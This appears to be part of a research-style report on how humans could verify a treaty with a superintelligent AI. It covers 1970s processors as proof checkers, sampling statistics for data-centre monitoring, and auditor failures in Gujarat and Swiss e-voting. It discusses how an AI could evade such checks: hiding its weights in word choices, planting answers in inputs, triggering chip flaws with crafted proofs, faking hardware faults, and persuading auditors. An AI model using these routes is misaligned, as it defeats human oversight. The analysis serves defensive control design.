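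Kütt and Glaser had not yet shown that anyone could inspect the chip in their device without destroying it. They planned to try X-ray microscopy or look for a way to prove the chip's age. A company still makes 6502s, and a chip with an old label may be new. The Apple also contains other chips, and the prototype's high-voltage supply is a modern module. Kütt and Glaser suggest a simpler computer built only for this task, with the program on punched cards.

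People can alter a chip in ways that ordinary inspection misses. Glaser considers it basically impossible to hide a back door in something as simple as a 6502. That is plausible if someone has compared the chip with the published circuit, but not if the chip has only passed its tests.

### Later devices, up to 2026

Glaser and colleagues moved the template onto a punched card, which needs no electronic storage. At each inspection the device displays a hash of the card, so the inspector can tell whether the host has swapped it. This assumes the host cannot find a second card with the same hash. That is reasonable for today's governments, but it is another assumed limit on the prover's power. The researchers would prefer to recognise the card by its physical features, which would avoid this assumption.

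In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024), the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also brings its own unit for receiving the result.

The newest device has no program. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit built from about 500 parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each roughly a centimetre in size, which an inspector can X-ray or test one by one. The device sends neutrons through an object and counts only those that arrive within an agreed time window. Comparing the counts from two such windows distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, with a difference six times the measurement error. Only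 15 of the parts handle the raw, potentially secret signal.

Kowitt and colleagues argue that 1980s computers ease the problem without removing it, because someone still has to verify the stored program. They are right, but a treaty based on proofs needs a programmable machine, because a circuit that counts pulses can't check a mathematical proof. Their circuit also leaves other parts to verify, including the detector, the cables and the power supply. They write that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of another's nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement.

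### Taking nine devices out of ten apart

If a thorough inspection ruins a device, the inspector can examine identical copies instead. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the supplier presents several copies and the inspector randomly picks some to use and others to take home and examine.

Suppose the supplier delivers ten devices, one of them rigged. The inspector picks one at random for use and takes the other nine apart. The rigged device has a 1/10 chance of being picked, and otherwise the inspector finds it. Rigging two is worse for the supplier, because the inspector always finds at least one.

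This works only if the inspector can recognise tampering. If no inspection can reveal the change, the supplier can rig all ten devices, and the inspector will approve nine rigged devices and use the tenth. The table shows how often a rigged device goes into use without the inspector detecting any tampering. It assumes that each examination has the same, independent chance of revealing the tampering.

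| Chance that an examination reveals tampering | Cheat succeeds by rigging one device | Cheat succeeds by rigging all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 39% |
| 0% | 10% | 100% |

The third row overstates the inspector's chances. If all ten devices have the same hidden change and the inspector's microscope can't show it, examining nine is no better than examining one, and supplying more devices doesn't help. If there is a 10% chance that the method can reveal this kind of change at all, rigging every device succeeds 90% of the time.

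Kowitt and colleagues suggest keeping two devices and using them interchangeably. If a supplier rigs two out of ten, the chance that the draw keeps both rigged devices is 1 in 45, but relying on this figure also means assuming that examining the other eight would reveal tampering.

When examination does work, having more devices to choose from makes it less likely that a rigged one goes into use. Princeton Engineering puts the cost of the 6502 prototype at about $250, so a thousand would cost about $250,000, and a single rigged one among them would have only a 0.1% chance of being used. With ten devices, a 90% risk of exposure may deter a government that wants to hide a few warheads, but a superintelligence might need to succeed only once, so ten would be too few. MacArthur and colleagues also warn that random selection is not enough by itself, because the inspector must still know that nobody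 has changed the chosen device after the draw.

Vavrek and colleagues tested a way to check a detector for tampering without taking it apart. The inspector runs the detector with 100 random settings, including random times on its clock, and records the results. After the host has had the detector, the inspector repeats the runs with the same settings. In their trial, 38 of the 100 runs gave suspicious results, because the hidden program activated whenever the clock showed a time between 2 and 3 p.m. But they point out that a test with caesium would miss a program that acts only when it detects plutonium or weapons-grade uranium. Random test files would also almost certainly miss a chip that errs only on a proof containing a secret trigger.

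### Could a 6502 check a treaty proof?

Unlike warhead inspectors, the humans in a treaty can check the proof in their own building, because it isn't secret, and can examine the machine afterwards for as long as they like. They would mainly worry that the AI had influenced the chip before they bought it, for example by helping to design it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a verifier who distrusts a chip's designer must check both that the chip matches its design and that the design has no back door. Both tasks are far easier with 4,237 transistors than with billions.

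The drawback is that these processors are slow. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) reports a checker that verifies Metamath's main library, translated into the checker's own compact format, in less than 0.2 seconds on a modern processor. A modern processor carries out very roughly 10 billion instructions a second, 25,000 times as many as a 6502, which carries out about 400,000. The 6502 also handles only 8 bits at a time instead of 64, so it might need ten times as many instructions. Together, these differences would make it 250,000 times slower, and checking the whole library would take about 14 hours.

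That estimate leaves out memory. A 6502 can directly address only 64 kilobytes, so it would have to keep fetching pieces of the proof from outside. If this made the job ten times slower, checking the library would take about six days; if a hundred times slower, about two months. These figures are rough, and someone would have to write the checker to test them, but even two months fits between two quarterly decisions if the treaty limits proofs to about the length of that library.

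Checking a Lean proof on a 6502 would be impractical. In tests from November 2026 on the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares Lean checkers, the official kernel took 34 minutes to check Lean's main library, and nanoda, another checker, took 16. At the same slowdown, nanoda would need nearly eight years on a 6502, and it uses about 90,000 times as much memory as the chip can address. The AI would therefore have to write its proof in a format like Metamath Zero's.

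A simple checker also suits old hardware because engineers could store it on punched cards or in permanent memory. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026), which describes a system built on Metamath Zero, calls for a verifier that is small enough for one person to understand in full and never needs to change once it is correct. Lean's checkers change so often that they would need new cards every few weeks.

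The outside memory would probably be a modern chip, so it needs care. If it only supplies the proof, it can do little harm, because a sound checker never accepts a false claim, whatever file it receives. But the checker also has to use this memory to store the theorems it has already verified. If the chip replaced one of these with a false statement, later steps could build on it and the checker would accept a false proof. Computer scientists have known since the 1990s how to detect such changes with a short fingerprint based on secret random numbers, which the humans could also generate with their dice.

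A hundred old computers could also divide the work, each checking a hundredth of the file, because each theorem's proof depends only on the statements of earlier theorems. But then one bad computer could let a false theorem through, so several computers would have to check each part.

### Processors that silently miscalculate

Chips can also give wrong answers without any sabotage. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) reported that some processors at Google occasionally produced wrong results that factory tests had missed, and linked the problem to smaller and more elaborate circuits. Engineers usually assume that a faulty processor will crash rather than give wrong results.

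*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in every thousand chips in Google's data centres silently miscalculates. In tests, a typical defective processor gave about one wrong output every 1,200 hours (820,000 per billion hours). Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of random error.

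If the humans pick a modern chip at random and run the checker for an hour, these rates imply about a one in 1.2 million chance of a wrong output. Most such errors would be harmless to the humans, since changing a random bit is much more likely to make a valid proof fail than to make a false one pass. But an honest AI could lose its budget if its valid proof is rejected, so the humans should check again before acting on a rejection.

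Running the proof again can catch an error, but the same chip may repeat the mistake. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective graphics processors from a large cluster that trains AI models. The errors depended on the data and the particular chip, and often appeared only as the chip aged. Standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Testing a chip once is therefore not enough to trust it, and the second run should use a different chip. If two chips fail independently, the chance that both give a wrong output during the hour is less than one in a trillion.

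Repeating every computation is impractical for data centres. Mitra and colleagues describe the energy and time required as a large overhead, and Meta discusses repeating only some training steps on other machines. A treaty that needs four verdicts a year leaves ample time and energy to run the computation for each one ten times.

Independence is harder to assume when the prover is hostile. An AI that knew of a defect in one chip might write a proof that triggers it. The humans can make this much harder by freezing the proof file before rolling dice to choose which chips will check it, since a defect in one chip is probably absent from the others. That doesn't help against a design flaw, which every copy shares. Checking the proof on chips with unrelated designs would help, and so would comparing results from different governments' machines.

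### Chips older than the AI

Kütt and Glaser's argument from age is even stronger for AI than for warheads. A government in the 1970s could have wanted to sabotage its rival's computers, but no AI then could have planned anything, so a chip made at the time can't contain a back door that an AI put there. It may still contain accidental flaws. In the original 6502, for example, one jump instruction reads half of its destination from the wrong place if that destination is stored across two memory pages. Programmers learned to avoid this flaw decades ago. A superintelligence might find flaws that nobody knows about, but the chip has so few transistors that humans can simulate all of it and look for them too.

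If age were the only concern, the humans could use much newer chips, since no AI capable of sabotage existed when engineers designed the computers of 2010. An ordinary computer from that year could run today's Lean checkers in hours. But nobody can inspect its transistors one by one, and its designers left flaws such as the one Spectre exploits. The humans could use both kinds of machine, checking a compact version of the proof on a 6502 and a Lean version on a 2010 computer.

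The supply of old chips is fixed, and inspection uses it up. The 6502's current manufacturer estimates that total production may have reached ten billion, but the chips made today come from factories that an AI might influence. If a government bought a thousand old chips for each quarterly draw and destroyed 999 of them, a stock of 100,000 would last 25 years. Fifty governments doing the same would use it up in six months. They could make it last longer by drawing once and guarding the chosen machine for years, though the machine would eventually wear out. It would also be wise to collect the chips early, since an old chip is good evidence only if nobody could have swapped it after capable AI appeared.

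Once the stock is gone, the humans could build a processor from parts they can see. The 6502 replica made of separate transistors runs at about a twentieth of the original's speed, so the 14-hour check would take about 12 days, plus the time lost to memory. Its transistors are common parts that a buyer can pick at random from many suppliers and test individually. But 64 kilobytes of memory is more than half a million bits, and building that from separate transistors would take far more parts than the processor.

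## Checking without a shared chip: the 2026 data-centre proposals

Nuclear inspectors and their hosts have spent decades looking for an electronic device that both would trust. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) recommends that people planning AI agreements between rival states largely give up that search. In his design, each side uses its own machines and the two sides compare the answers. One of the schemes in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) still needed a data centre that both sides had verified. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, and his paper is a working draft that invites corrections.

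Suppose the United States and China agree to run only approved AI models. In a Chinese data centre, China is the prover and the United States is the verifier, and in an American one they swap roles. The verifier wants to know which models ran, but the prover doesn't want to reveal its customers' messages or its models' weights. Cankaya assumes that each government colludes with all its companies and has hackers as good as any in the world.

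### From the cable to the verdict

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the device that records the traffic, and Cankaya's own paper adds the rest of the system. A customer's question and the model's reply go through these steps:

1. **Copying.** The messages travel as light through a glass fibre. A passive splitter, in its simplest form two fibres with their cores fused together, sends part of the light down a second fibre to the verifier's recording device.
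2. **Fingerprinting.** The device computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy, which it compares with hashes computed on its own machines. If the device tried to send anything else, the prover would see it.
3. **Storing.** The prover keeps the messages, with a list stating which model produced which traffic.
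4. **Sampling.** Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must bring the matching messages to a closed room inside its own data centre, and it fails the check if they are missing or have a different hash.
5. **Recomputing.** The room holds at least three small computer clusters from different suppliers. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. Each reruns the request on the declared model and tests whether the result is the same and the model is on the approved list.
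6. **Comparing.** A verdict leaves the room only if all the clusters agree on it, and both sides see what leaves.

Light can carry hidden messages in its timing or wavelength, so a device belonging to the prover converts the verifier's signals to electricity and back into light. The verifier doesn't trust that device either, so another splitter returns a copy of its output, which the verifier can check for changes.

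The comparison protects each side as long as its own cluster works. If the American cluster is honest, no false "compliant" can leave the room, because that cluster's output would differ. An honest Chinese cluster likewise prevents false accusations and the theft of secrets. A dishonest cluster can only block the verdict. Blocking still leaks a little information, because people outside notice that no verdict has arrived, and a cluster could do it on purpose to send a single bit. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

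These checks fail if one attack makes every cluster give the same wrong answer, as Kumar's file did with Lean's two checkers. Cankaya therefore asks for different hardware and software in each cluster. He also notes that an attacker can practise on a replica and wait until the attack works reliably.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips that neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes giving each side a small, simple machine that supervises a fast, untrusted one. The small machine passes on the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed output, so a rigged fast machine can't simply repeat it.

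### Random numbers that neither side controls

Internet traffic contains numbers that have to be unpredictable, such as the one that starts the count of packets in a connection. If the prover chose these numbers, it could use them to smuggle information out. If the verifier chose them, it could do the same with the prover's secrets. Cankaya and colleagues have the two sides choose them jointly:

1. Each side picks random bits in secret and sends a commitment, for example a hash of the bits mixed with some random padding.
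2. When both commitments have arrived, each side reveals its bits, and the other checks them against the commitment.
3. They combine the two strings. Where the bits differ the result is 1, and where they match it is 0, so 0110 and 1011 give 1101.

The result is random if either side chose its bits randomly, because each of the other side's bits then has an even chance of being flipped. Without the commitments, the side that revealed second could choose bits that produced any result it wanted. Even with them, a side that has seen the other's bits can refuse to reveal its own if it dislikes the result, so the rules must count a refusal as a fault.

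The parties could also use a joint draw to choose the samples for the closed room. In Cankaya's design the verifier chooses them alone, which meets its own need for samples the prover can't predict. But the prover may suspect that the verifier isn't choosing at random and is instead targeting the prover's most interesting customers. A joint draw would settle that.

### What 300 clean checks show

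Let *p* be the share of requests that violate the agreement, and suppose a check never misses a violation. One randomly chosen request is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

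The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that the violating share is below about 1%. If the share were 1%, 300 checks would all come back clean only 4.9% of the time.

The formula doesn't include the total number of requests, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. Producing a cryptographic argument for one request took 803 seconds on one chip for a fairly small model. Even if the prover had to supply an argument for each sampled request, 100 chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, could handle about 10,800 a day.

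The table applies the rule to this fleet. The last two columns show what a clean day leaves open.

| Checks a day | Violating share is below (95% confidence) | Violations a day this still allows | Chance of catching a single violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 170 million | 1 in 57 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 17 million | 1 in 5.7 million |
| 10,800 | 0.028% | 4.7 million | 1 in 1.6 million |
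| 108,000 | 0.0028% | 470,000 | 1 in 160,000 |

Sampling therefore works well against violations that have to happen often, such as serving millions of customers with a banned model, but it is nearly useless against a single request that helps someone design a weapon or a single command that starts a copy of the AI elsewhere. To have a 95% chance of catching one bad request, the verifier would have to check 95% of all requests. Repeated cheating raises the chance of detection only slowly. At 10,800 checks a day, a prover that cheats a thousand times daily has about a 21% chance of being caught within a year.

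The rule also assumes that a check detects every violation it meets. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ *n*. If it can't detect some kind of violation at all, clean checks provide no evidence about that kind, however many are run.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. A verifier can settle whether a hash matches or a model is on a list, but Cankaya would also have AI inspectors judge whether a request served a forbidden purpose. If they wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, 10,800 checks would produce about 11 false alarms a day. One reader of the forum version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, objected that a cheat could hide among these until the verifier learned to ignore them. Cankaya admits in the paper that a mismatch doesn't show whether malice or a malfunction caused it, and that the parties need an agreed procedure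 for finding out, but he doesn't specify one. This is a serious gap because penalties won't deter a cheat who can always blame a faulty chip.

### What the designs assume

Even between states, the designs require several things that comparing answers can't supply:

- The verifier knows where all the relevant chips are.
- Both sides can inspect the parts that direct the light, such as splitters and one-way links. Cankaya thinks this is feasible because these parts contain no logic, and people can examine the glass under a microscope or take it to a laboratory.
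- Guards and sensors make sure that the monitored cables are the only way out of the building.
- Each side has at least one honest machine of its own. Cankaya would have each side distrust any processor it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it.

Another reader challenged the assumption about the chips. If a government and its companies can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about, the reader argued, the parties need a trusted way of tracking chips before any of this is useful. Cankaya replied that this problem is very important but outside the scope of his paper, and that the solutions are more political than technological. That limit is fair for a paper about monitoring known data centres, but the register clause is about machines outside the register, which is the problem Cankaya leaves out. The recording devices could at most help to show that no copy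 leaves a registered site.

The 2026 data-centre proposals can't yet fully verify an AI's replies by rerunning the computation. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so a rerun may not reproduce a reply exactly, and the check has to tolerate small differences. A prover can hide information in its choice among the tolerated replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of one. Their example fleet of 200,000 chips produces 400 million tokens a second, so it could leak 40 million bits a second while every reply passed inspection. That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A prover that faked hardware failures at the normal rate could send only about 1,000 bits a day.

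The remedy is to make reruns exact by recording the software versions, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests they processed together. A forum reader thought this would mean freezing or endlessly retesting all the software in a data centre. Cankaya answered that programs for running finished models already mostly give identical results under identical conditions. The reader accepted this for those programs but not for training. Exact reruns therefore look achievable for a treaty about running models, but much less certain for one about training them.

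The recording devices also don't detect secret work whose results stay inside the building. Cankaya suggests an optional test for this, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces under a tight time limit, so that no room is left for a hidden program. The test would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of machines and hours for their storage drives.

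Nobody has built the whole system yet. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the centre's upfront cost, so cost is not the main obstacle. But Cankaya and colleagues write that their device still needs testing in practice. *Fides*, which describes an open-source prototype of such a recording device, cites a review by the hardware company Amodo Design of 17 engineering tasks that the approach requires. Four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track.

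### When the prover is a superintelligence

Cankaya can accept imperfect checks because he assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden. Under a rule he takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. A state that cheats still has a territory, an economy and neighbours afterwards, so it has a lot to lose if it is caught. An escaped superintelligence may have nothing that humans can take away. Its loss from getting caught would then be close to zero, and even a 99% chance of detection wouldn't deter it. A forum reader made a similar point, that deterrence works only on an adversary that cares about the futures in which it gets caught. To stop an adversary that can't be deterred, humans have to detect the violation before it is complete, for instance by holding back outgoing data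 until they have checked it.

It is also harder to assume that each side has an honest machine. An American agency that distrusts Chinese chips can use American ones. But if the AI has helped to design chips, or the software that engineers use to design them, in every country, no country has a domestic chip in the sense Cankaya needs. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique gives enough protection against tampered chips and recommends several layers of defence. Those layers help less if the AI has influenced all of them. Adding machines from rival governments has the same weakness. The rivals have every reason to expose each other, and their machines are independent of one another, but the AI may have influenced them all. The humans could use a processor older than the AI, such as the 6502, for the small supervising machine.

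But an old processor can't rerun a modern AI model, so the fast machine has to be new. Withholding the claimed answer from it may then achieve little. The prover supplies the inputs, so an AI that has also tampered with the fast machine's chips could hide the desired answer in the inputs, where those chips would find it. Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on what a prover can hide in inputs, because customers may write anything.

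Exact reruns also lose much of their value when the model is the adversary. They can show that a reply is what the declared model computes from the declared question, but that computation may itself be the problem. An AI with access to its own weights could encode them in its choice of words. Every rerun would reproduce the hidden message, so comparing machines would not reveal the leak. The humans could try to keep the AI from reading its weights, or limit how much text leaves the site.

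The hashes are easier to replace, because the humans could guard a copy of the full traffic instead, as they would guard the logs for an interactive proof. The example fleet would produce about 7 petabytes of traffic a day if each token leaves in about 200 bytes of packaging, as Cankaya and colleagues estimate. Most of that is repetitive and would compress well. States can't simply hand each other such records, but humans dealing with an AI have less reason to hide the traffic from themselves. They would still have to protect customers' privacy.

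The humans and the AI can still make random choices together, by almost the same method, if only the humans make a commitment. The humans roll dice and commit to the result, the AI announces its number openly, and the humans then reveal theirs. Some commitments hide their contents even from a reader with unlimited computing power, and the sender can cheat only by solving a hard problem in order to open the commitment in two ways. Since the humans are the sender here, they would have to solve the hard problem to cheat, not the AI, as in the interactive proofs that keep data secret.

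The comparison of verdicts carries over best, applied to the proof checker instead of the data centre. The humans could check the quarterly proof on several machines with unrelated histories and release the budget only if all of them accept it. Checking a proof involves no rounding and no judgement about anyone's purpose, so machines that work properly and haven't been tampered with give the same answer. The humans can also check the entire file, so they don't need the 3 ÷ *n* rule or its tolerance for rare violations. They still need at least one machine that the AI can't make accept an invalid proof.

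### What the AI would need from the humans

The AI takes risks as well. The humans could claim that a valid proof had failed, invent a violation, or accept the AI's compliance and then withhold the budget.

A false claim about the proof is the easiest for the AI to answer. The AI could run its own machine alongside the humans' machines, with splitters that send the same file to all of them and show every verdict to everyone. If the humans' machines reject the proof and the AI's machine accepts it, the disagreement is recorded, so neither side can present its own answer as the agreed one. The AI can then publish the proof for any government or university to check. The humans lose nothing by letting the AI's machine take part, as long as its "accept" never counts without an "accept" from the humans' machines.

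The AI can check an accusation about traffic through a monitored cable against its own record, since both sides received the same light. An accusation about events elsewhere is harder to refute. Suppose the humans announce that they have found a copy of the AI on an unregistered computer. If they hold the AI's weights, they could have started the copy themselves and blamed the AI, and no comparison of machines would show who had started it. The AI might therefore ask for a third party to examine the evidence, or for a rule that humans must account for every copy of the weights they hold.

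Humans may also control all the information the AI receives. They may own the building, the cables and every chip it runs on, including the machine it is supposed to trust, so they could show it a false verdict or a false report that the budget has been released. Humans have a similar worry about chips that the AI influenced. Comparing machines can't resolve this worry for either party if the other controls all of them. A superintelligence might notice inconsistencies in a faked world, but it would have to rely on its own skill and not on the treaty.

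Even a verdict that everyone accepts doesn't force the humans to keep their promises. The people who signed the treaty may leave office, and their successors may see no reason to honour it. In Nardo's proposal for deals with AIs, the AI names people it trusts to keep a promise that no court would enforce. A proof-based treaty could reduce what is at stake at any one time by releasing computing power in small amounts. If the humans default after one quarter, the AI loses that quarter's reward and can stop cooperating. This doesn't work for a promise never to delete the AI, because a deleted AI can't respond.

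## The auditors: pollution inspectors in Gujarat and Swiss electronic voting

Most of the people a treaty protects would never see a proof, a checker or a data centre. They would rely on a few auditors to do three jobs that a checker can't: approve the specification, inspect the sites on the register and the machines that run the checker, and report the verdict to everyone else each quarter.

An auditor can do any of these jobs badly because they are incompetent, dishonest or persuaded by the AI. An incompetent auditor overlooks the loophole that lets 101 machines share a copy of the AI. A dishonest auditor sees it and keeps quiet, perhaps for money. A persuaded auditor sees it and believes it is harmless. Training reduces incompetence, and checking on auditors reduces dishonesty. Persuasion is harder to deal with because the persuaded auditor is skilled, would pass a lie detector, and may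 convince colleagues.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on dishonest auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the law requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years. Of 473 plants, they randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four features:

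- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

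Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully where the new rules applied but kept making the plants that paid them directly look cleaner than they were. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so the old system's main problem was dishonesty, which better incentives greatly reduced. But the experiment introduced all the new rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

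### What a treaty could copy

In a treaty, the AI would be in the plant's position, and so would anyone who profits from it, such as the company that runs it or a government that depends on it. All of them would want auditors to report that the AI had complied. The parties could easily copy central payment by filling a fund before the treaty starts and using it to pay auditors the same amount whatever they report.

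Assigning auditors at random would also help protect a treaty with a superintelligence, but only in part. If the treaty body rolls dice on the morning of an inspection to pick five auditors from a pool of 200, nobody can spend months trying to corrupt those five in particular. But a superintelligence that can hold 200 conversations at once might be able to corrupt the whole pool, which a company would struggle to do.

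Repeat checks work wherever a second person can take the same reading. Suppose a second team repeats one inspection in five, and the auditors don't know which. An auditor who falsifies one report has a 20% chance of exposure, and one who falsifies ten has a chance of 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. Repeat checks suit the serial numbers in a data centre or the words on the checker's screen, but not the approval of a specification, which has no true reading to compare with. A second auditor can only give another opinion, and both may have missed the same thing.

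### A false count with an accepted proof

In Switzerland, auditors missed a serious flaw, although nobody has shown that any of them was dishonest. Swiss Post, the national postal service, offered online voting with software from the Spanish company Scytl. Four cantons (Swiss states) had used the first version since 2016, and it was certified for up to half of their voters. Swiss Post wanted approval to offer a new version to all voters. Federal rules required that auditors be able to detect any manipulation of the count, provided at least one server-side component followed the protocol.

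Online votes need such protection because they are secret, so nobody can recount them with the voters' names attached. Four servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes, re-encrypt them and remove part of the encryption, so that nobody can link a decrypted vote to a voter. A dishonest server could swap some votes during its shuffle, so each server has to supply a cryptographic argument that the votes coming out are the ones that went in.

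Swiss law also required Swiss Post to publish the source code, which it did in February 2019. Four outside researchers who were new to the code then found several ways to manipulate votes and still produce proofs that passed. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, reports that they had read only a small fraction of the code.

The most serious flaw was in how a server commits to certain numbers early in its argument. In a simplified version, the commitment to a number *a* is *H*<sup>*r*</sup> × *G*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *r* is a secret random number and *H* and *G* are public. Suppose the server knows that *G* = *H*<sup>5</sup>. If it commits to 1 with *r* = 7, it publishes *H*<sup>7</sup> × *H*<sup>5</sup> = *H*<sup>12</sup>. Later it can claim it committed to 2 with *r* = 2, because *H*<sup>2</sup> × *H*<sup>10</sup> is also *H*<sup>12</sup>. A server that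 can change its numbers like this can swap votes and still pass the check.

Working out such a relation from *G* and *H* alone should be infeasible. But Scytl's code made each public number by raising a known number to a random power, and that power is the secret needed to cheat. The count was therefore safe only if each server erased its own secret. This was like a Zcash ceremony whose only participant was the party the proof was meant to check.

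Scytl had a formal proof that its system was secure. Haines and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error, but it assumed that the shuffle argument was sound, which was false. The specification described the unsafe way of making the numbers, and the instructions for checking an election didn't include a test of how they were made. Scytl later said the program already contained code for making them safely. As far as the researchers knew, no official auditor had noticed that the program didn't use that code.

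A second flaw was in the proof that a server had decrypted the votes correctly. The proof used the Fiat–Shamir method, but the hash that produced the challenge left out part of the statement, so a cheat could finish the proof first and then pick a false statement to fit it. With some inside information, a dishonest person running the server could have turned votes they disliked into nonsense. The invalid votes would have looked odd, but the proof would still have passed the official check.

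Swiss Post withdrew the system before the votes of May 2019. Swissinfo reported that the Federal Chancellery, the government office that authorises online voting, had no sign that anyone had manipulated earlier votes. The publication also helped voters in New South Wales, Australia, where an election at the time was using Scytl software that had one of the same flaws and whose code had not been open to public review.

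Haines and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had planted the flaws. They added that someone who wanted a back door would do best to choose one that could pass for an accident. Treaty auditors would face the same uncertainty whenever they found a mistake in something the AI had helped to write.

### How Switzerland changed its reviews

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020) concluded that the existing controls had not been effective enough. Under the old rules, the company that supplied the voting system hired the accredited body that examined its cryptography and software, much as plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors. The Chancellery now chooses and pays the examiners. Experts it consulted thought certificates mattered less than the examiners' knowledge, so cryptographers now also examine the software and how the cantons and Swiss Post run it.

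The cantons must also ensure that the source code and documentation are public, and offer a permanent reward for finding bugs. In a four-week hacking contest in 2019, nobody managed to change a vote, although the published code contained flaws that would have allowed it. The contest mainly tested whether outsiders could break in, whereas the flaws would have helped an insider.

The new rules came into force in July 2022, and online voting resumed the next year. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems*, examiners now check the cryptographic protocol, the software, the operations and the system's resistance to break-ins. They have published several rounds of reports, most recently in May 2026. In July 2026, people using 5,479 internet addresses took part in a public test. They submitted 85 reports, of which Swiss Post confirmed six, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss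 Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). The most serious bug could have made the voting server unavailable but could not have altered votes. This is a much better result than in 2019, but the count of confirmed bugs comes from Swiss Post, which runs the system.

Electronic voting still failed in one canton that year, for a reason outside the reviewed software. On March 8, 2026, officials in Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes, so they could not count them. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*, an outside review of four cantons including Basel-Stadt, was two months old at the time. Swissinfo (2026) traces the problem to PIN-protected USB sticks and says it had no connection with Swiss Post's system. Investigators found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud.

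Five other cantons still offered online voting on November 29, 2026, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026), and all five plan to expand it. Basel's trials remain suspended. The Basel case matters for a treaty because it shows that proofs of a correct count don't help if officials can't produce a count. An honest AI could similarly lose its computing budget because of a storage device that nobody had thought to examine.

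### Five auditors and one common cause

Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) notes that three USB keys failed in Basel. If each key had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a million. A shared cause, whether a technical fault or sabotage, is therefore much more likely than three independent failures.

The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose five auditors examine a treaty's specification, any one of them can stop it, and each has a 10% chance of missing a loophole. If they fail independently, all five miss it with probability 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.00001. Now add a 1% chance of some event that makes all five miss it together. The total becomes

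0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01001,

which is about a thousand times higher. The table shows what happens with more or fewer auditors.

| Auditors | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00000001% |

After the third auditor, adding more barely reduces the risk, but halving the chance of a common-cause failure nearly halves it. If the auditors face a fresh 1% risk every quarter, the chance that a common cause defeats them at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33%.

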